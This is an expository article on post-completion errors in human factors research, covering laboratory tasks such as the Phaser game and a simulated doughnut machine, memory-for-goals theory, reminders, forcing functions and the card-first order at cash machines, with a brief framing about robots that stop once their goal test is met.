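# Post-completion errors and checklists in human factors, and what they teach about hazards robots leave behind

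## Omissions after the goal is reached

A post-completion error occurs when a person achieves a task's main goal but omits a step that the task still requires. The usual example is a customer who takes money from a cash machine and walks off without their bank card. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, used this as their typical case in trying to explain why people make the error. Post-completion errors are a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures and how better design can reduce their errors.

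Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, mention other familiar cases, such as the fuel cap left off the car and the original left in the photocopier. The person omits the post-completion step, which Li, Blandford and colleagues (2005), in *Post-completion errors in problem solving*, describe as a final "clean up" step. This step is peripheral to what the person wanted, as taking the card back is when someone withdraws cash, and it usually exists only because of how someone built the device or arranged the task.

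A robot that stops once it meets its goal test (the check a program runs to decide whether its task is done) may leave the same kind of step undone, such as turning off a burner or a tap. The cause may be different, since the robot need not have forgotten anything. Psychologists, airlines and hospitals have worked on the human error for decades, and the question is how much of what they learned applies to robots.

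### Slips, lapses and mistakes

An omission error is any failure to carry out a required step, whether from a moment's distraction or from ignorance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), the psychologist James Reason classifies these errors by what the person intended. If the plan was sound but the actions did not follow it, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a failure of execution, such as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as when a nurse gives a dose late. If the actions went as intended but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. Reason's example is a junior doctor who fails to adjust a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that the disease requires it.

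In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman describes a person who turns an oven's thermostat to maximum, believing this will heat the oven faster. This is a mistake, because ovens do not work that way. If the person then leaves and forgets to come back, that is a memory lapse, and the two errors together can start a fire.

Forgetting a bank card is a lapse in Reason's scheme. Researchers often call it a "slip" instead, because many writers classify every error that is not a mistake as a slip. Li, Blandford and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (2008), call the error a cognitive slip and, a few lines later, attribute it to memory lapses. They differ from Reason only in vocabulary, and under either scheme the customer knows that the card comes back.

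A 2005 experiment by Li and colleagues provides decent evidence for that last claim. The researchers gave volunteers puzzles about ferrying people and goods across a river, some of which required a final move that sent the empty boat, or whatever carried the passengers, back to the other side. In a check during training, all 36 volunteers whose data they analyzed recognized this step as part of the solution, and 33 rated it very important. The volunteers later omitted it on 44 of 96 opportunities. The check used the practice puzzle, so it shows that people understood this sort of step, but not that each of them had taken in the relevant sentence of every later story. Still, ignorance is a poor explanation for such a high failure rate among people who had just marked the step as important.

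Repeated attempts give better evidence of whether someone forgot a step or never learned it. Byrne and Bovair point out that people make post-completion errors frequently but not every time, whereas someone who never learned a step will always miss it. Li and colleagues relied on this in their 2008 study, in which volunteers ran a simulated doughnut machine and had to clean it after each order. Two volunteers omitted the cleaning on every trial, and the researchers excluded their data because they had probably misunderstood the task.

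### Four places where an omission can start

Reason divides carrying out an action into four stages: forming the plan, storing the intention until it is time to act, executing the action, and monitoring progress. An omission can occur at any stage. Suppose a cook boils pasta on a gas burner and should turn off the gas before sitting down to eat.

The plan itself may leave out the final step. The cook thinks of water, salt, pasta and colander but doesn't count turning off the burner as part of the job, perhaps because the kettle and the toaster at home switch themselves off. By Reason's test of intention, this error is a mistake rather than a lapse of memory, because the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate.

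A cook who does plan to turn off the gas must keep that intention in mind for ten minutes while doing other things, and a phone call or a child's request can make the cook forget. Reason describes several degrees of this forgetting. At one extreme, a person feels uneasy that they should be doing something but has no idea what. At the other, a person carries out a plan, believes it complete and later finds that they left something out, like the letter still lying on the hall table. Forgetting the burner is usually of this last kind, so the cook feels no unease.

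People can also leave out a step they still intend to do. A cook who means to turn off the burner lifts the pot with both hands, turns to the sink, and goes on to drain, serve and carry plates, as on evenings when dinner came out of the microwave and there was no burner to turn off. James Reason estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of this type, in which a well-practiced routine takes over at a moment of inattention. Interruptions can also cause omissions, because a cook who comes back from answering the door may believe the job is further along than it is and skip a step.

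Monitoring can also fail. Before sitting down, the cook glances around the bright kitchen, sees an empty pot and full plates, and misses the low blue flame. James Reason counts monitoring as one of the stages where an omission can originate, although strictly speaking a missed check only leaves an earlier omission uncorrected.

Reason predicts that omissions should be the most frequent type of error because there are so many of these possible breakdowns, and adds that they are. But the number of breakdowns doesn't establish their frequency, since failures at all four stages could be rare. The four stages are more useful as a warning about diagnosis, because the burner is left lit whichever stage failed. A cook who never planned to turn it off needs instruction, which won't help a cook who knew to turn it off but answered the phone.

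### Remembering at the right moment

People use prospective memory to store an intention and recall it on time. Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, define it as the ability to remember to complete a task at the appropriate moment in the future. Retrospective memory is memory for what one has already learned, such as the name of a restaurant. People try to recall a restaurant's name when they want it, but they don't try to recall an intention they have forgotten, so something has to remind them of it at the right time.

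When skilled people's memory fails, it seems to be mostly by failing to act on an intention. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 reports that people in US airline operations had filed with a safety reporting system in 2001. They found 75 that described a memory failure by pilots. In 74 of these, the pilots had failed to act on an intention, and in the other, a crew recalled another crew's clearance instead of their own. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often pilots forget, and the researchers think they undercounted. Still, the difference between 74 and 1 is large enough that the pattern would hold even with considerable bias. Experienced pilots do not forget how to lower the landing gear, and most of the facts they need are printed within reach.

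A cue usually brings an intention back to mind. According to Nowinski and colleagues, a good cue is strongly linked to the particular intention and is likely to be noticed when the action is due. A cockpit warning that calls out "Gear, Gear" meets both conditions. One pilot in their sample devised a cue that met only the first. The crew had switched on two fuel pumps to use up about 800 pounds of fuel from the center tank, and the pilot started a clock with no alarm as a reminder to switch them off. The crew then began discussing how high the aircraft could safely climb in turbulence, and when the pilot next looked up, the tank had just reached zero.

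Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, supplied the term false completion signal for an event that makes a task seem finished while a required step remains. Examples are copies coming out of a photocopier, money in the customer's hand at a cash machine, and food on the plate in a kitchen. The signal draws attention away just when the last step is due, and often nothing else in view reminds the person of that step. In Byrne and Bovair's account, reaching the main goal also removes the support that was keeping the last step active in memory.

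### Checklists, prompts and forcing functions

A checklist is a written list of items that someone does or confirms at a fixed point in a task. At a cash machine, it could be a notice reading "card, cash, receipt" that the customer runs through before turning away. *Checklists*, a primer from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends them for work that people do on autopilot, where errors come from distraction or fatigue. The primer describes them as less suited to errors of judgment, such as a wrong diagnosis, which may call for training and supervision instead. Somebody also has to remember to use the list. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff in August 1987, and US investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. The checklist would have had them confirm that the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces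 that add lift at low speed, were extended.

A prompt is a signal that reminds someone of a step, such as a beep that sounds while the card is still in the slot. A prompt that comes only when the step is due is a just-in-time cue. The customer no longer has to remember to consult anything, but must hear the beep and know what it means, and can still leave without the card.

A forcing function is a design that blocks the next action, or withholds the goal, until the person has done the required step. *The Design of Everyday Things* distinguishes three forms. An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. The design researcher Dan Lockton gives the example of a cash machine that keeps the notes inside until the customer has taken the card. A lock-in keeps an operation going until the user has dealt with what remains, as when a program will not close until the user decides whether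 to save the work. A lockout keeps people away from a danger, like a gate on a public staircase that stops people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement.

*A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (Wan and Bolton, 2021) broadens the term "forcing function" to include "soft" ones, such as warning signs and training. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting remedies, because a person can ignore a sign but cannot take cash that the machine has not yet released.

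They also note a problem specific to post-completion errors. A forcing function ordinarily works by blocking whatever follows the omitted step, but when the omitted step is the last one, there is nothing left to block. The designer then has to reorder the task so that the goal comes last, or use softer measures such as alarms. Returning the card before the cash is one such reordering, since the machine can withhold the cash until the card is taken. Sometimes the designer can block the next task instead. For example, they report that some modern cars will not start unless the fuel cap is in place.

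Opening a microwave oven's door stops the cooking, so nobody can take the food out and leave the oven running. But taking pasta off a gas burner doesn't turn off the flame, so a cook can leave it burning.

The main drawback of forcing functions is that they annoy people. Train drivers have tied down the "dead man's switch", which they must keep pressed for the train to run, and Lockton notes that cars that would not start without a fastened seatbelt were unpopular. Wan and Bolton worry that a design that permits only the expected actions also prevents people from improvising when something unexpected happens.

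### Strict cases and related ones

A railway accident in January 2005 involved a post-completion error in the strict sense, unlike some other accidents in this literature. According to Ratwani and Trafton, a crew achieved its goal of finishing work on the track, then left without returning a mainline switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine then ran onto the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

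The crew of Flight 255 failed to set the flaps before takeoff, when their goal was still ahead of them, so achieving it could not have drawn their attention away. The omission still resembles forgetting a bank card, because the crew knew the step and surely intended to do it, but did not remember it in time.

Thirteen of the reports that Nowinski and colleagues read show how such an omission can happen even when no goal has been completed. In each, a crew landed without clearance, and in all but one the crew had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the tower. Controllers normally tell pilots to switch at once, but in these cases they had told the crews to switch later, at a given point on the approach, so the cue came well before the crew had to act and had faded by then.

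The line between the two kinds is not always sharp, because it depends on what counts as the main goal. Ratwani and Trafton classify the forgotten email attachment as a post-completion error, which is correct only if the sender's goal was to write the message rather than to deliver the file.

Cockpit omissions are good evidence about interruptions, missing cues and checklist habits, but they cannot show whether reaching a goal itself makes people forget the last step. Showing that requires strict cases, in which the omitted step comes after the goal is reached, and preferably experiments. A robot that halts when its goal test is met resembles the strict cases in timing. The cause, however, may be closer to that of the cook who never planned to turn off the gas, or the two volunteers who failed to clean the doughnut machine on every trial. The cook had not forgotten anything, and the volunteers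 probably hadn't either.

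## Why people skip the last step in laboratory tasks

People make post-completion errors too rarely for researchers to learn much by watching them use photocopiers, and an observer can't tell what someone was thinking about when they forgot a step. So psychologists have built computer games with a last step that is easy to forget. They teach volunteers, usually students, to play the game correctly, then give them something extra to remember or interrupt them at a chosen moment.

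### The Phaser task

Most of the early laboratory work used one game, the Phaser task, which Byrne and Bovair reported in 1997. The player has to switch on a component called the tracker to fire at an enemy spaceship, and switch it off once the ship is destroyed. Leaving the tracker on is a post-completion error because the player has already achieved the main goal of destroying the ship.

Byrne, Maurier and colleagues describe the game in more detail in *Routine Procedural Isomorphs and Cognitive Control Structures*, which reports later experiments that used essentially the same method. The game had twelve steps, most of them single clicks on a button, and a Star Trek story to keep undergraduates interested. Volunteers learned it from a manual and trained until they had completed it three times without an error. About a week later, they played it again while listening to a stream of spoken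 letters. Now and then a beep sounded, and they had to give the last three letters they had heard. They lost points for mistakes in either task, so they had some reason to take care over both.

Li and colleagues (2008) give the main figures from Byrne and Bovair's original study. With no extra memory task, players left the tracker on in 13 of 140 opportunities, or 9.3 percent. Byrne and Bovair then gave some players letters to remember and measured everyone's working memory capacity, which is roughly how much a person can keep in mind while doing something else. High-capacity players without letters left the tracker on about 15 percent of the time, and low-capacity players with letters did so about 75 percent of the time. High-capacity players with letters and low-capacity players without them did not differ significantly.

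The evidence for an effect of load is stronger than the evidence for an effect of capacity, because the experimenters could decide who had to remember letters but could not control players' memory capacity. Players with less capacity may also have learned the game less well. Still, the capacity result fits with research on other tasks. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021) reviews several studies in which people with low capacity made more errors after an interruption than people with high capacity.

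Byrne and Bovair explained their results with a computer model built in CAPS, a framework in which a limited supply of activation keeps items available in memory. The player's knowledge forms a hierarchy, with "destroy the ship" at the top and subgoals such as charging the weapon and switching off the tracker underneath. Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann (2015) summarize how the model works in *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection*. While the ship is still there, the main goal is active and passes activation to the subgoals, which pass it to the individual steps. A subgoal remains available only while its activation is above a threshold. When the ship blows up, the main goal is met and stops passing activation to the subgoals, but the player still has to switch off the tracker. A player with little else to remember may have enough activation left to do so. If the player is also remembering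 three letters, which draw on the same supply, the subgoal falls below the threshold and the player moves on without switching off the tracker.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, agreed with much of this but objected to how the model explains forgetting. In CAPS, total activation is fixed, so a finished goal loses activation only when something else takes it up. Old goals would therefore linger and interfere when a person has little to think about. This implies that people should make more errors as their memory load falls, which is the opposite of what happens. Byrne and Bovair's model correctly produced its errors under high load, so the objection applies mainly to easy tasks that leave most of a person's memory free. It is still serious, because taking a card out of a cash machine is one of those tasks.

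### Goals that fade with time

Altmann and Trafton's theory, called memory for goals, treats an intention as an ordinary memory that fades with time. Many earlier models kept goals in a "stack", like a pile of plates, where finishing one goal uncovers the next one intact. Those models implied that people would never leave the original in the copier.

In the newer theory, the most active goal at any moment directs what a person does. The activation of a goal, *m*, depends on how often the person has retrieved it and how old it is:

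m = ln(n / √T)

Here *n* is the number of retrievals since the person formed the goal, and *T* is the goal's age. The paper's examples are correct if *T* is measured in tenths of a second, the time the model takes for one retrieval. A goal with activation below zero can't be retrieved unless something raises its activation.

Suppose someone forms a goal and rehearses it for a second and a half, retrieving it once every tenth of a second. After these 15 retrievals, its activation is ln(15 / √15), or about 1.35. They then turn to something else and stop rehearsing. Activation falls to zero when the goal is 22.5 seconds old. At 75 seconds, *T* is 750 and activation is ln(15 / √750), or about −0.60. Activation also fluctuates at random, and with the amount of noise Altmann and Trafton assume, a goal at −0.60 would rise above zero on about 12 percent of attempts. This is one reason a person can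 forget a step on one occasion and remember it on the next.

Rehearsing for three seconds would keep the goal just above zero at 75 seconds. But people form new goals all the time, and the more they rehearse each one, the more the old ones get in the way later. Altmann and Trafton estimated the effect for people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, who formed a new goal about every seven seconds. Their formulas give these values:

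| Time spent rehearsing each goal | Activation of the new goal at its peak | Expected activation of the strongest old goal | Age at which the goal falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.35 | 0.71 | 22.5 seconds |
| 3.0 seconds | 1.70 | 1.40 | 90 seconds |

With half a second of rehearsal, the person loses track of the goal before the next one arises. With three seconds, the new goal is only slightly stronger than the old ones, which easily intrude. Altmann and Trafton conclude that one to two seconds is about right for this puzzle. These times depend on how fast goals arise, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how often people forget a bank card.

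If goals only faded, people would usually forget the last step. Altmann and Trafton accept this, and say the error is the default in their theory. People usually do remember, so something must bring the step back to mind. Altmann and Trafton call this priming. Like a pilot's reminder, it needs a noticeable cue that the person has already linked to the goal.

The cue can be in the surroundings, such as the beep a ticket machine makes when it returns change. It can also be the previous step. If someone has often picked up their copies and then lifted the lid, picking up the copies reminds them to lift the lid. The main goal is also a cue, and in this respect the newer explanation includes Byrne and Bovair's.

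### Interrupting the doughnut maker

If the previous step cues the last one, an interruption between the two should make people skip the last step far more often than an interruption anywhere else. Li and colleagues tested this with their simulated doughnut machine. Volunteers read an order and then worked through five compartments in a fixed sequence, from the dough port to the fryer. They had to switch on each compartment with a selector before entering its settings. The settings disappeared when they clicked OK, so nothing on the screen showed how far they had got.

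Pressing a button marked "Process/Clean" then brought up a report of how many doughnuts the volunteer had made. After closing the report, the volunteer had to press the same button again to clean the machine before turning to a second computer to fetch the next order. The report was a false completion signal, and the machine also displayed a prompt to fetch the next order.

On most trials the screen switched abruptly to 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. When this interruption came between closing the report and cleaning the machine, volunteers forgot to clean the machine 29.8 percent of the time. They forgot 8.9 percent of the time when it came earlier in the job, and 8.6 percent when there was no interruption. The last two rates are practically the same, so the arithmetic made people more likely to forget only when it came just before the cleaning step.

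The theory explains this well. A volunteer who is interrupted earlier still has to close the report, and closing it cues the cleaning. An interruption after the report is closed comes between the cue and the cleaning, and the intention to clean has faded by the time the arithmetic is over.

The screen may also have misled people. Someone returning from the arithmetic at that point saw a machine in its starting state and a prompt to collect a new order, and could reasonably have concluded they had already cleaned it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the next task competes with the cleaning, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the missing cue from that of a screen that made the job look finished.

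Ratwani and Trafton (2009), in *Developing a Predictive Model of Postcompletion Errors*, found a similar effect in a different task. Thirty-six students filled orders to buy and sell shares by entering details in eight boxes. A window then confirmed the order, and after closing it they had to click a "Complete Order" button. They missed this click on 11.1 percent of trials with interruptions and 1.4 percent of trials without, which works out to 24 errors against 3. Each interruption lasted only 15 seconds. The error rate after an interruption right before the last step was probably higher than 11.1 percent, because only two of each student's six interrupted trials included one at that point.

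The researchers also tracked the students' eye movements. In this task and in an earlier one about ships, looking at the last button before the next action cut the estimated odds of the error by a factor of more than 200. An equation that the researchers had fitted to the earlier task also worked on the new one. Given one error and one correct step, it assigned the higher risk to the error 96 percent of the time.

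This helps predict errors, but it is weaker evidence of what causes them. People generally look at a button before clicking it, so a student who had already remembered the step would look at the button anyway. The evidence for fading was weaker, because the risk of an error rose over time in the share-trading task but time made no significant difference in the earlier task.

### When the last step is only sometimes needed

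In the Phaser task, players may repeat the other steps several times before they destroy the ship, but they switch off the tracker only once, so they get less practice at this last step. Li and colleagues wondered whether this made it easier to forget, and ran a second experiment in which the doughnut machine needed cleaning on only a third of the orders. At the start of those orders, a notice told volunteers that there was gunk in the machine and asked them to clean it afterward. They had to click OK to dismiss the notice, so they almost certainly saw it.

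The 34 volunteers forgot to clean 41.2 percent of the time when the interruption came just before the cleaning, 17.6 percent when it came earlier and 23.5 percent when there was none. The difference between the last two rates could easily be due to chance. Even the rate without an interruption was higher than in the first experiment, where people forgot about one time in twelve. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two experiments used different people, and each person in the second had only two cleaning trials of each kind.

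Li and colleagues later realized that they had changed more than the amount of practice. Volunteers now had to find out at the start of an order whether to clean and remember this until the end, which made the cleaning a test of prospective memory. Trafton and Harrison (2023) have since extended the theory to such tasks in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* and fitted it to data from a classic 1990 experimental design.

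Volunteers also cleaned the machine when they should not have, in 45 of 408 opportunities (about 11 percent). Interruptions made no reliable difference to how often this happened. Volunteers made a similar number of the opposite error, forgetting to clean 56 times when they should have, but in half as many opportunities.

Li and colleagues suggest that closing the report had become weakly linked to cleaning. The link would have been too weak to bring cleaning to mind every time it was needed but, with some random noise, strong enough to bring it to mind sometimes when it wasn't. They add that volunteers may have lost track of whether they had seen the notice. Interruptions affected forgotten cleanings but not unneeded ones, which suggests that the weak link isn't the full explanation.

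Other psychologists study a related problem, in which an intention persists after it is no longer needed. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* (2022) describes the usual experiment. Volunteers learn to press a key whenever they see a certain symbol, and the researchers then tell them that this part is over. The symbol later reappears during a different task, and the researchers look for signs that it still brings the old intention to mind.

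Always doing the last step is a safe habit only if the step is harmless when nobody needs it. When the volunteers did an unneeded cleaning, the only consequence was a warning beep. But a cook who switches off every burner on the way out of a kitchen will sometimes ruin a stew that somebody else has left to simmer.

### How special is the last step?

Most of the earlier studies had counted only post-completion errors, so nobody could tell whether load or interruptions affected the last step more than any other. Li and colleagues recorded every error their volunteers made. Besides forgetting to clean, volunteers sometimes went to the wrong compartment, and sometimes went to the right one but forgot to switch it on with the selector. The rates for the first experiment are averages across volunteers:

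| Error | Interruption just before the step | Interruption earlier | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to clean | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Going to the wrong compartment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Forgetting the selector | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

An interruption just before a step made people more likely to lose their place in the middle of the job and more likely to forget the final cleaning step. Both error rates rose by a little over 20 percentage points, with no significant difference between the two increases. People in the middle of an order had not achieved any goal yet, so reaching the goal can't be what makes interruptions harmful. An interruption could also make a pilot lose their place halfway down a checklist.

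The column without interruptions shows that volunteers almost never went to the wrong compartment but forgot the last step, cleaning, about one time in twelve. Something about this step makes it easy to forget even when nothing has gone wrong. This is the experiment's best evidence that post-completion errors are more than ordinary slips that happen to fall at the end of a task. However, the cleaning step came after the goal, it followed a false completion signal, and another task was waiting. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

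Forgetting the selector is also an omission error, but interruptions did not make it more common. Li and colleagues had expected this. They reasoned that people have to recall the selector deliberately because it is a peculiarity of the machine and not part of the natural sequence of making doughnuts. But as they point out, the memory for goals theory does not make this distinction, because it treats every step as linked to its neighbors in the same way.

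It's also unclear why cleaning, which looks like another step the machine requires, should follow the same pattern as the natural steps. And volunteers forgot to use the selector for the first compartment on about a third of all trials, twice the overall rate for cleaning, the last step. Li and colleagues guess that people have more to keep in mind at the start of an order.

Experiments by Byrne and colleagues provide some support for a distinct post-completion effect. They compared the Phaser with a second game, the Transporter, which had the same structure but different buttons and layout. Across 164 volunteers, errors peaked at different steps in the two games, except that both had a peak at the fourth step. In the Phaser, this step was clicking the power button again after charging the weapon. In the Transporter, it was switching off a scanner after locking on to a signal.

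Each of these steps tidies up after a subgoal, and the researchers count forgetting it as a post-completion error even though the main goal hasn't been reached yet. So the effect doesn't depend on one screen design or on finishing the whole task. The other peaks, which differed between the games, must have had other causes.

Later models are meant to explain all these errors with one mechanism. Tamborello and colleagues used a task in which 300 students made seven simple judgments about a letter and a digit in a fixed order, with interruptions averaging 13 to 32 seconds. In their model, each step primes the next one most strongly and the ones after that a little. Random noise occasionally makes a later step more active than the correct one, and the person skips ahead. After an interruption, people have recovered only part of the context, so the correct step gets less priming and noise has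 more influence. People repeat a step when noise makes their memory of an earlier step stronger than their memory of the one they just completed.

The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the students' average error rates. The abstract of *A Generalized Process Model of Human Action Selection and Error* (Tamborello and Trafton, 2014) describes an earlier version that covered post-completion errors in two form-filling tasks and skipped steps in storytelling. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* later reported that one model reproduced both the effect of interruptions in the share-trading task and the combined effect of load and capacity in the Phaser task.

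Tamborello and colleagues conclude that a post-completion error works like any other omission, except that the skipped step is isolated from the rest of the task. This seems right, but much of the explanation depends on that exception. The students in their task skipped a step about 1 percent of the time when nobody interrupted them, far less often than the doughnut makers forgot to clean. A single mechanism can produce both rates only if the model already includes the weak connection between the last step and the others. Matching known results also shows only that a mechanism could produce them.

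*Distraction and action slips in an everyday task* (2005), a study of coffee making, discusses another possible explanation, in which people stay on course by briefly checking what they have done. On this account, someone who adds sugar twice has not checked whether it was already in. Similarly, someone who skips the last step would have failed to pause and check whether the job was finished. Looking at the "Complete Order" button might be a check of this kind, and the eye-tracking results fit that idea about as well as they fit priming.

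### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Researchers designed these tasks to produce errors. The doughnut machine erased the volunteers' settings as they went, used one button for two purposes, and prompted them to start the next order before they had finished the last. The volunteers had only two practice runs. A cook who has used the same stove for years has had far more practice, and can see the burner. The percentages are therefore of little use for estimating how often people leave the gas on. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to hold outside the laboratory, because every volunteer used the same awkward machine with and without the interruption.

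People also differed a great deal in how often they forgot. In the first doughnut experiment, 11 of the 31 volunteers whose data the researchers analyzed never forgot to clean, and the other 20 made all 56 errors, so the average error rate of 29.8 percent does not describe a typical person very well.

People who expect interruptions may learn to cope with them. The doughnut makers were interrupted on 8 of their 11 trials. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026) compared groups of volunteers who were interrupted between 24 and 214 times in a task with several steps. The groups with more interruptions made fewer sequence errors on the interrupted tasks. If the same is true of last steps, experiments with frequent interruptions will underestimate the harm done by a rare one, such as a neighbor coming to the door while the pasta is boiling.

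Research in the 2020s has mostly dealt with interruptions in general rather than the last step. It has both added to and questioned the memory-for-goals theory. According to *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), various studies have found that people take longer to resume a task and make more errors after long interruptions than after short ones, as expected if goals fade from memory. Researchers have also extended the theory, proposing that people keep their place by combining a fading memory of the step they did last with general knowledge of the order of the steps. Tamborello and colleagues model recovery from an interruption this way.

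Researchers disagree about whether suspended goals fade, though. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) examines whether a suspended goal decays or whether people actively suppress it to get on with the interruption. The answer matters for last steps because the formula for activation has no term for suppression. A person who had suppressed a goal could have trouble resuming it even after a very short interruption.

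Some engineers already treat the laboratory findings as settled. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) presents a method for adding artificial mistakes to first-person videos of people carrying out procedures. The method includes post-completion errors and raises the error rate when the person is under a heavy mental load. This is a sensible use of the research, but the videos can't serve as evidence that people really make errors in that pattern, because the method builds the pattern in.

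## Cash machines and other designs that remove or prompt the last step

Customers couldn't leave their bank cards behind in the earliest cash machines, because the machines kept them. According to the Centre for Computing History's *ATM Punch-Cards, 1970s*, a customer put in a punched card, entered a number and received £10, and bank staff later processed the card and returned it. Customers started getting their card back at the end of the transaction only later in the 1970s. Banks therefore created this post-completion step while making the machines more convenient. IBM dates one of the newer machines, which it introduced with Lloyds Bank, to 1972. It took bank credit cards, which customers needed back straight away if they also used them in shops.

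### Which comes out first

A cash machine that takes in the card can return it before or after paying out. In an interview with the website Shmula, the interface designer Aza Raskin described paying out first as the normal order. The customer inserts the card, enters a PIN, chooses an amount and takes the cash, and then the machine returns the card. A card-first machine reverses the last two steps. With a swipe machine, the customer runs the card through a reader and never lets go of it.

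Writers on human error often describe this change but seldom give a date, a manufacturer or a count of lost cards. Ratwani and Trafton, for example, wrote in 2011 that most cash machines had switched to swiping, but gave no source. Swipe machines did exist by then. Low End Mac's *Automatic Frustration Machines, Part 2* describes using one at a 7-Eleven shop in 1999. The writer was pleased that it didn't swallow the card, because this saved about 30 seconds. Banks may also have bought these machines for their speed.

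A better source for the card-first order is a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. In that decision, about withdrawals made in December 2024, the service stated that a cash machine always presents the card before the cash. This is decent evidence that the order is now standard in Britain, but not of when the change happened. It is also hard to reconcile with what Ratwani and Trafton wrote about swiping, unless American and British machines differ.

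The claim that the new order stopped people losing their cards is plausible, but the writers who make it rely on reasoning and laboratory work and do not cite counts from banks. Historians have done little to fill this gap. Batiz-Lazo and Reid (2008), in *Evidence from the Patent Record on the Development of Cash Dispensing Technology*, found only a handful of systematic studies of the cash machine's history and complained that these repeat common wisdom. They were themselves interested in who invented the cash dispenser.

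### Why the order matters

Customers come for cash and rarely leave without it. While the money is still inside the machine, their main goal is unmet, and according to the memory theories, that goal still helps them remember the card. If they forget the card anyway, the machine pays out nothing, and they look for the reason. The design therefore works for customers who are tired or in a hurry, and even for those who never knew that the card comes back.

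Returning the card before the cash only works when the machine has something to withhold. A customer who only wants to know their balance has it as soon as it appears on the screen, and can walk off without the card whichever way the machine handles withdrawals. Returning the card early also ends the session. In the ombudsman's case, the customer's card went in at 10.25, the machine paid out £400 at 10.26, and the card went in again at 10.27 for a mini-statement. A machine that kept the card until the end could have done both in one session.

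The card-first order also leaves the cash as the last thing to collect, and some people forget it. ATM Marketplace's *Forgotten ATM cash* (2017) reported that banks presumably owed refunds to thousands of people in the UK who had left money in machines between 2006 and 2011. Most banks refunded such money automatically, so the total number of people who forgot their cash was probably higher. But without the number of withdrawals, nobody can calculate an error rate from this figure to compare with the rate for forgotten cards.

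Leaving the cash behind is not strictly a post-completion error, because the cash is the goal, but it may have a similar cause. Someone who learned on an older machine could take the card's return as the sign that they have finished, which would make it a false completion signal. Someone who turns to answer a friend after putting the card away could also forget that the notes are still to come. The bank can credit the account if the notes stay in the machine, but this doesn't help if the next person in the queue takes them.

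### Moving the step in the laboratory

Byrne and Davis tested a reordering of this kind in 2006, in the spaceship game where players forget to switch off the tracker. According to Li and colleagues, one version of the game required players to switch off the tracker before the task was complete. Other players kept the original game, and Byrne and Davis tried to improve their performance by praising their successes, reporting their failures, retraining them or just letting them practice.

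Players of the redesigned game never made the error. Errors fell over time in all the other groups, but Byrne and Davis detected no benefit from praise, reports of poor performance or retraining beyond the effect of practice.

This makes sense if the error is a lapse of memory, because neither praise nor retraining brings the tracker to mind when the ship blows up. The result suggests that managers who respond to each forgotten step with a reprimand and a refresher course will see little improvement, but it doesn't prove that these measures do nothing. A small benefit would be hard to detect when the error is already uncommon and practice is making it rarer in every group.

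The redesigned game's count of zero post-completion errors follows partly from the definition, because a step that comes before the goal can't be a post-completion step. Designers want to know whether people stop omitting the step in its new place. They have to at a card-first cash machine, which dispenses the cash only after the card is taken, but a cook could still ignore a notice to turn off the gas before lifting the pot.

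Ratwani and Trafton agree that redesign is the most effective remedy, but object mainly to its cost. Cockpit computers and nuclear power plant control panels are so tightly integrated that changing one part can require overhauling the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it. Redesign also removes only the weak points the designer has found, so a tired or distracted operator can still skip a different step.

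### Where a reminder should go

If a designer can't move a step, a reminder may be the next best thing. Reason argued in 2002 that designers can predict which steps people are likely to leave out, and so where to put reminders. A step is at risk if the previous step doesn't prompt it, it comes near the end of the task or after the main goal, it involves something out of sight, or it follows a false signal that the task is complete.

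Taking the last original out of a photocopier has all these features. The user has to take each earlier sheet off the glass to make room for the next, but no sheet follows the last one. The last original lies hidden under the lid while the copies pile up in view.

Reason had 95 people rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying, and they rated leaving the last original behind as the most common, as he had predicted. However, he did not watch people make copies. People tend to find out about a forgotten original, because they need it later or the next user brings it back. They may never notice that they failed to reset the machine from 20 copies to one, and would then underrate how often they do it.

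In the same paper, 147 undergraduates listed the ways they remember things they have to do. Sticky notes, diary entries and lists were the most common. Ten academic psychologists then judged how well each method met Reason's five criteria for a good reminder:

- It catches the person's attention at the moment they need to act.
- It is close to the step in both time and place.
- It gives enough context for the person to know when and where to act.
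- It tells the person what to do.
- It lets the person count off the items, if there are several.

The more popular methods tended to meet the criteria better, so students' habits agree with the theory. But students may be wrong about what works, and the study did not measure whether the reminders prevented omissions. Reason expected well-timed and well-placed reminders to make a "substantial dent" in omissions.

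In 2008, Chung and Byrne tested the timing of reminders by adding visual cues to the spaceship game. According to Li and colleagues' summary, one group of players saw a cue just before they had to switch off the tracker, which eliminated the error. Another group saw a static cue earlier in the task and did not do reliably better than players who had no cue.

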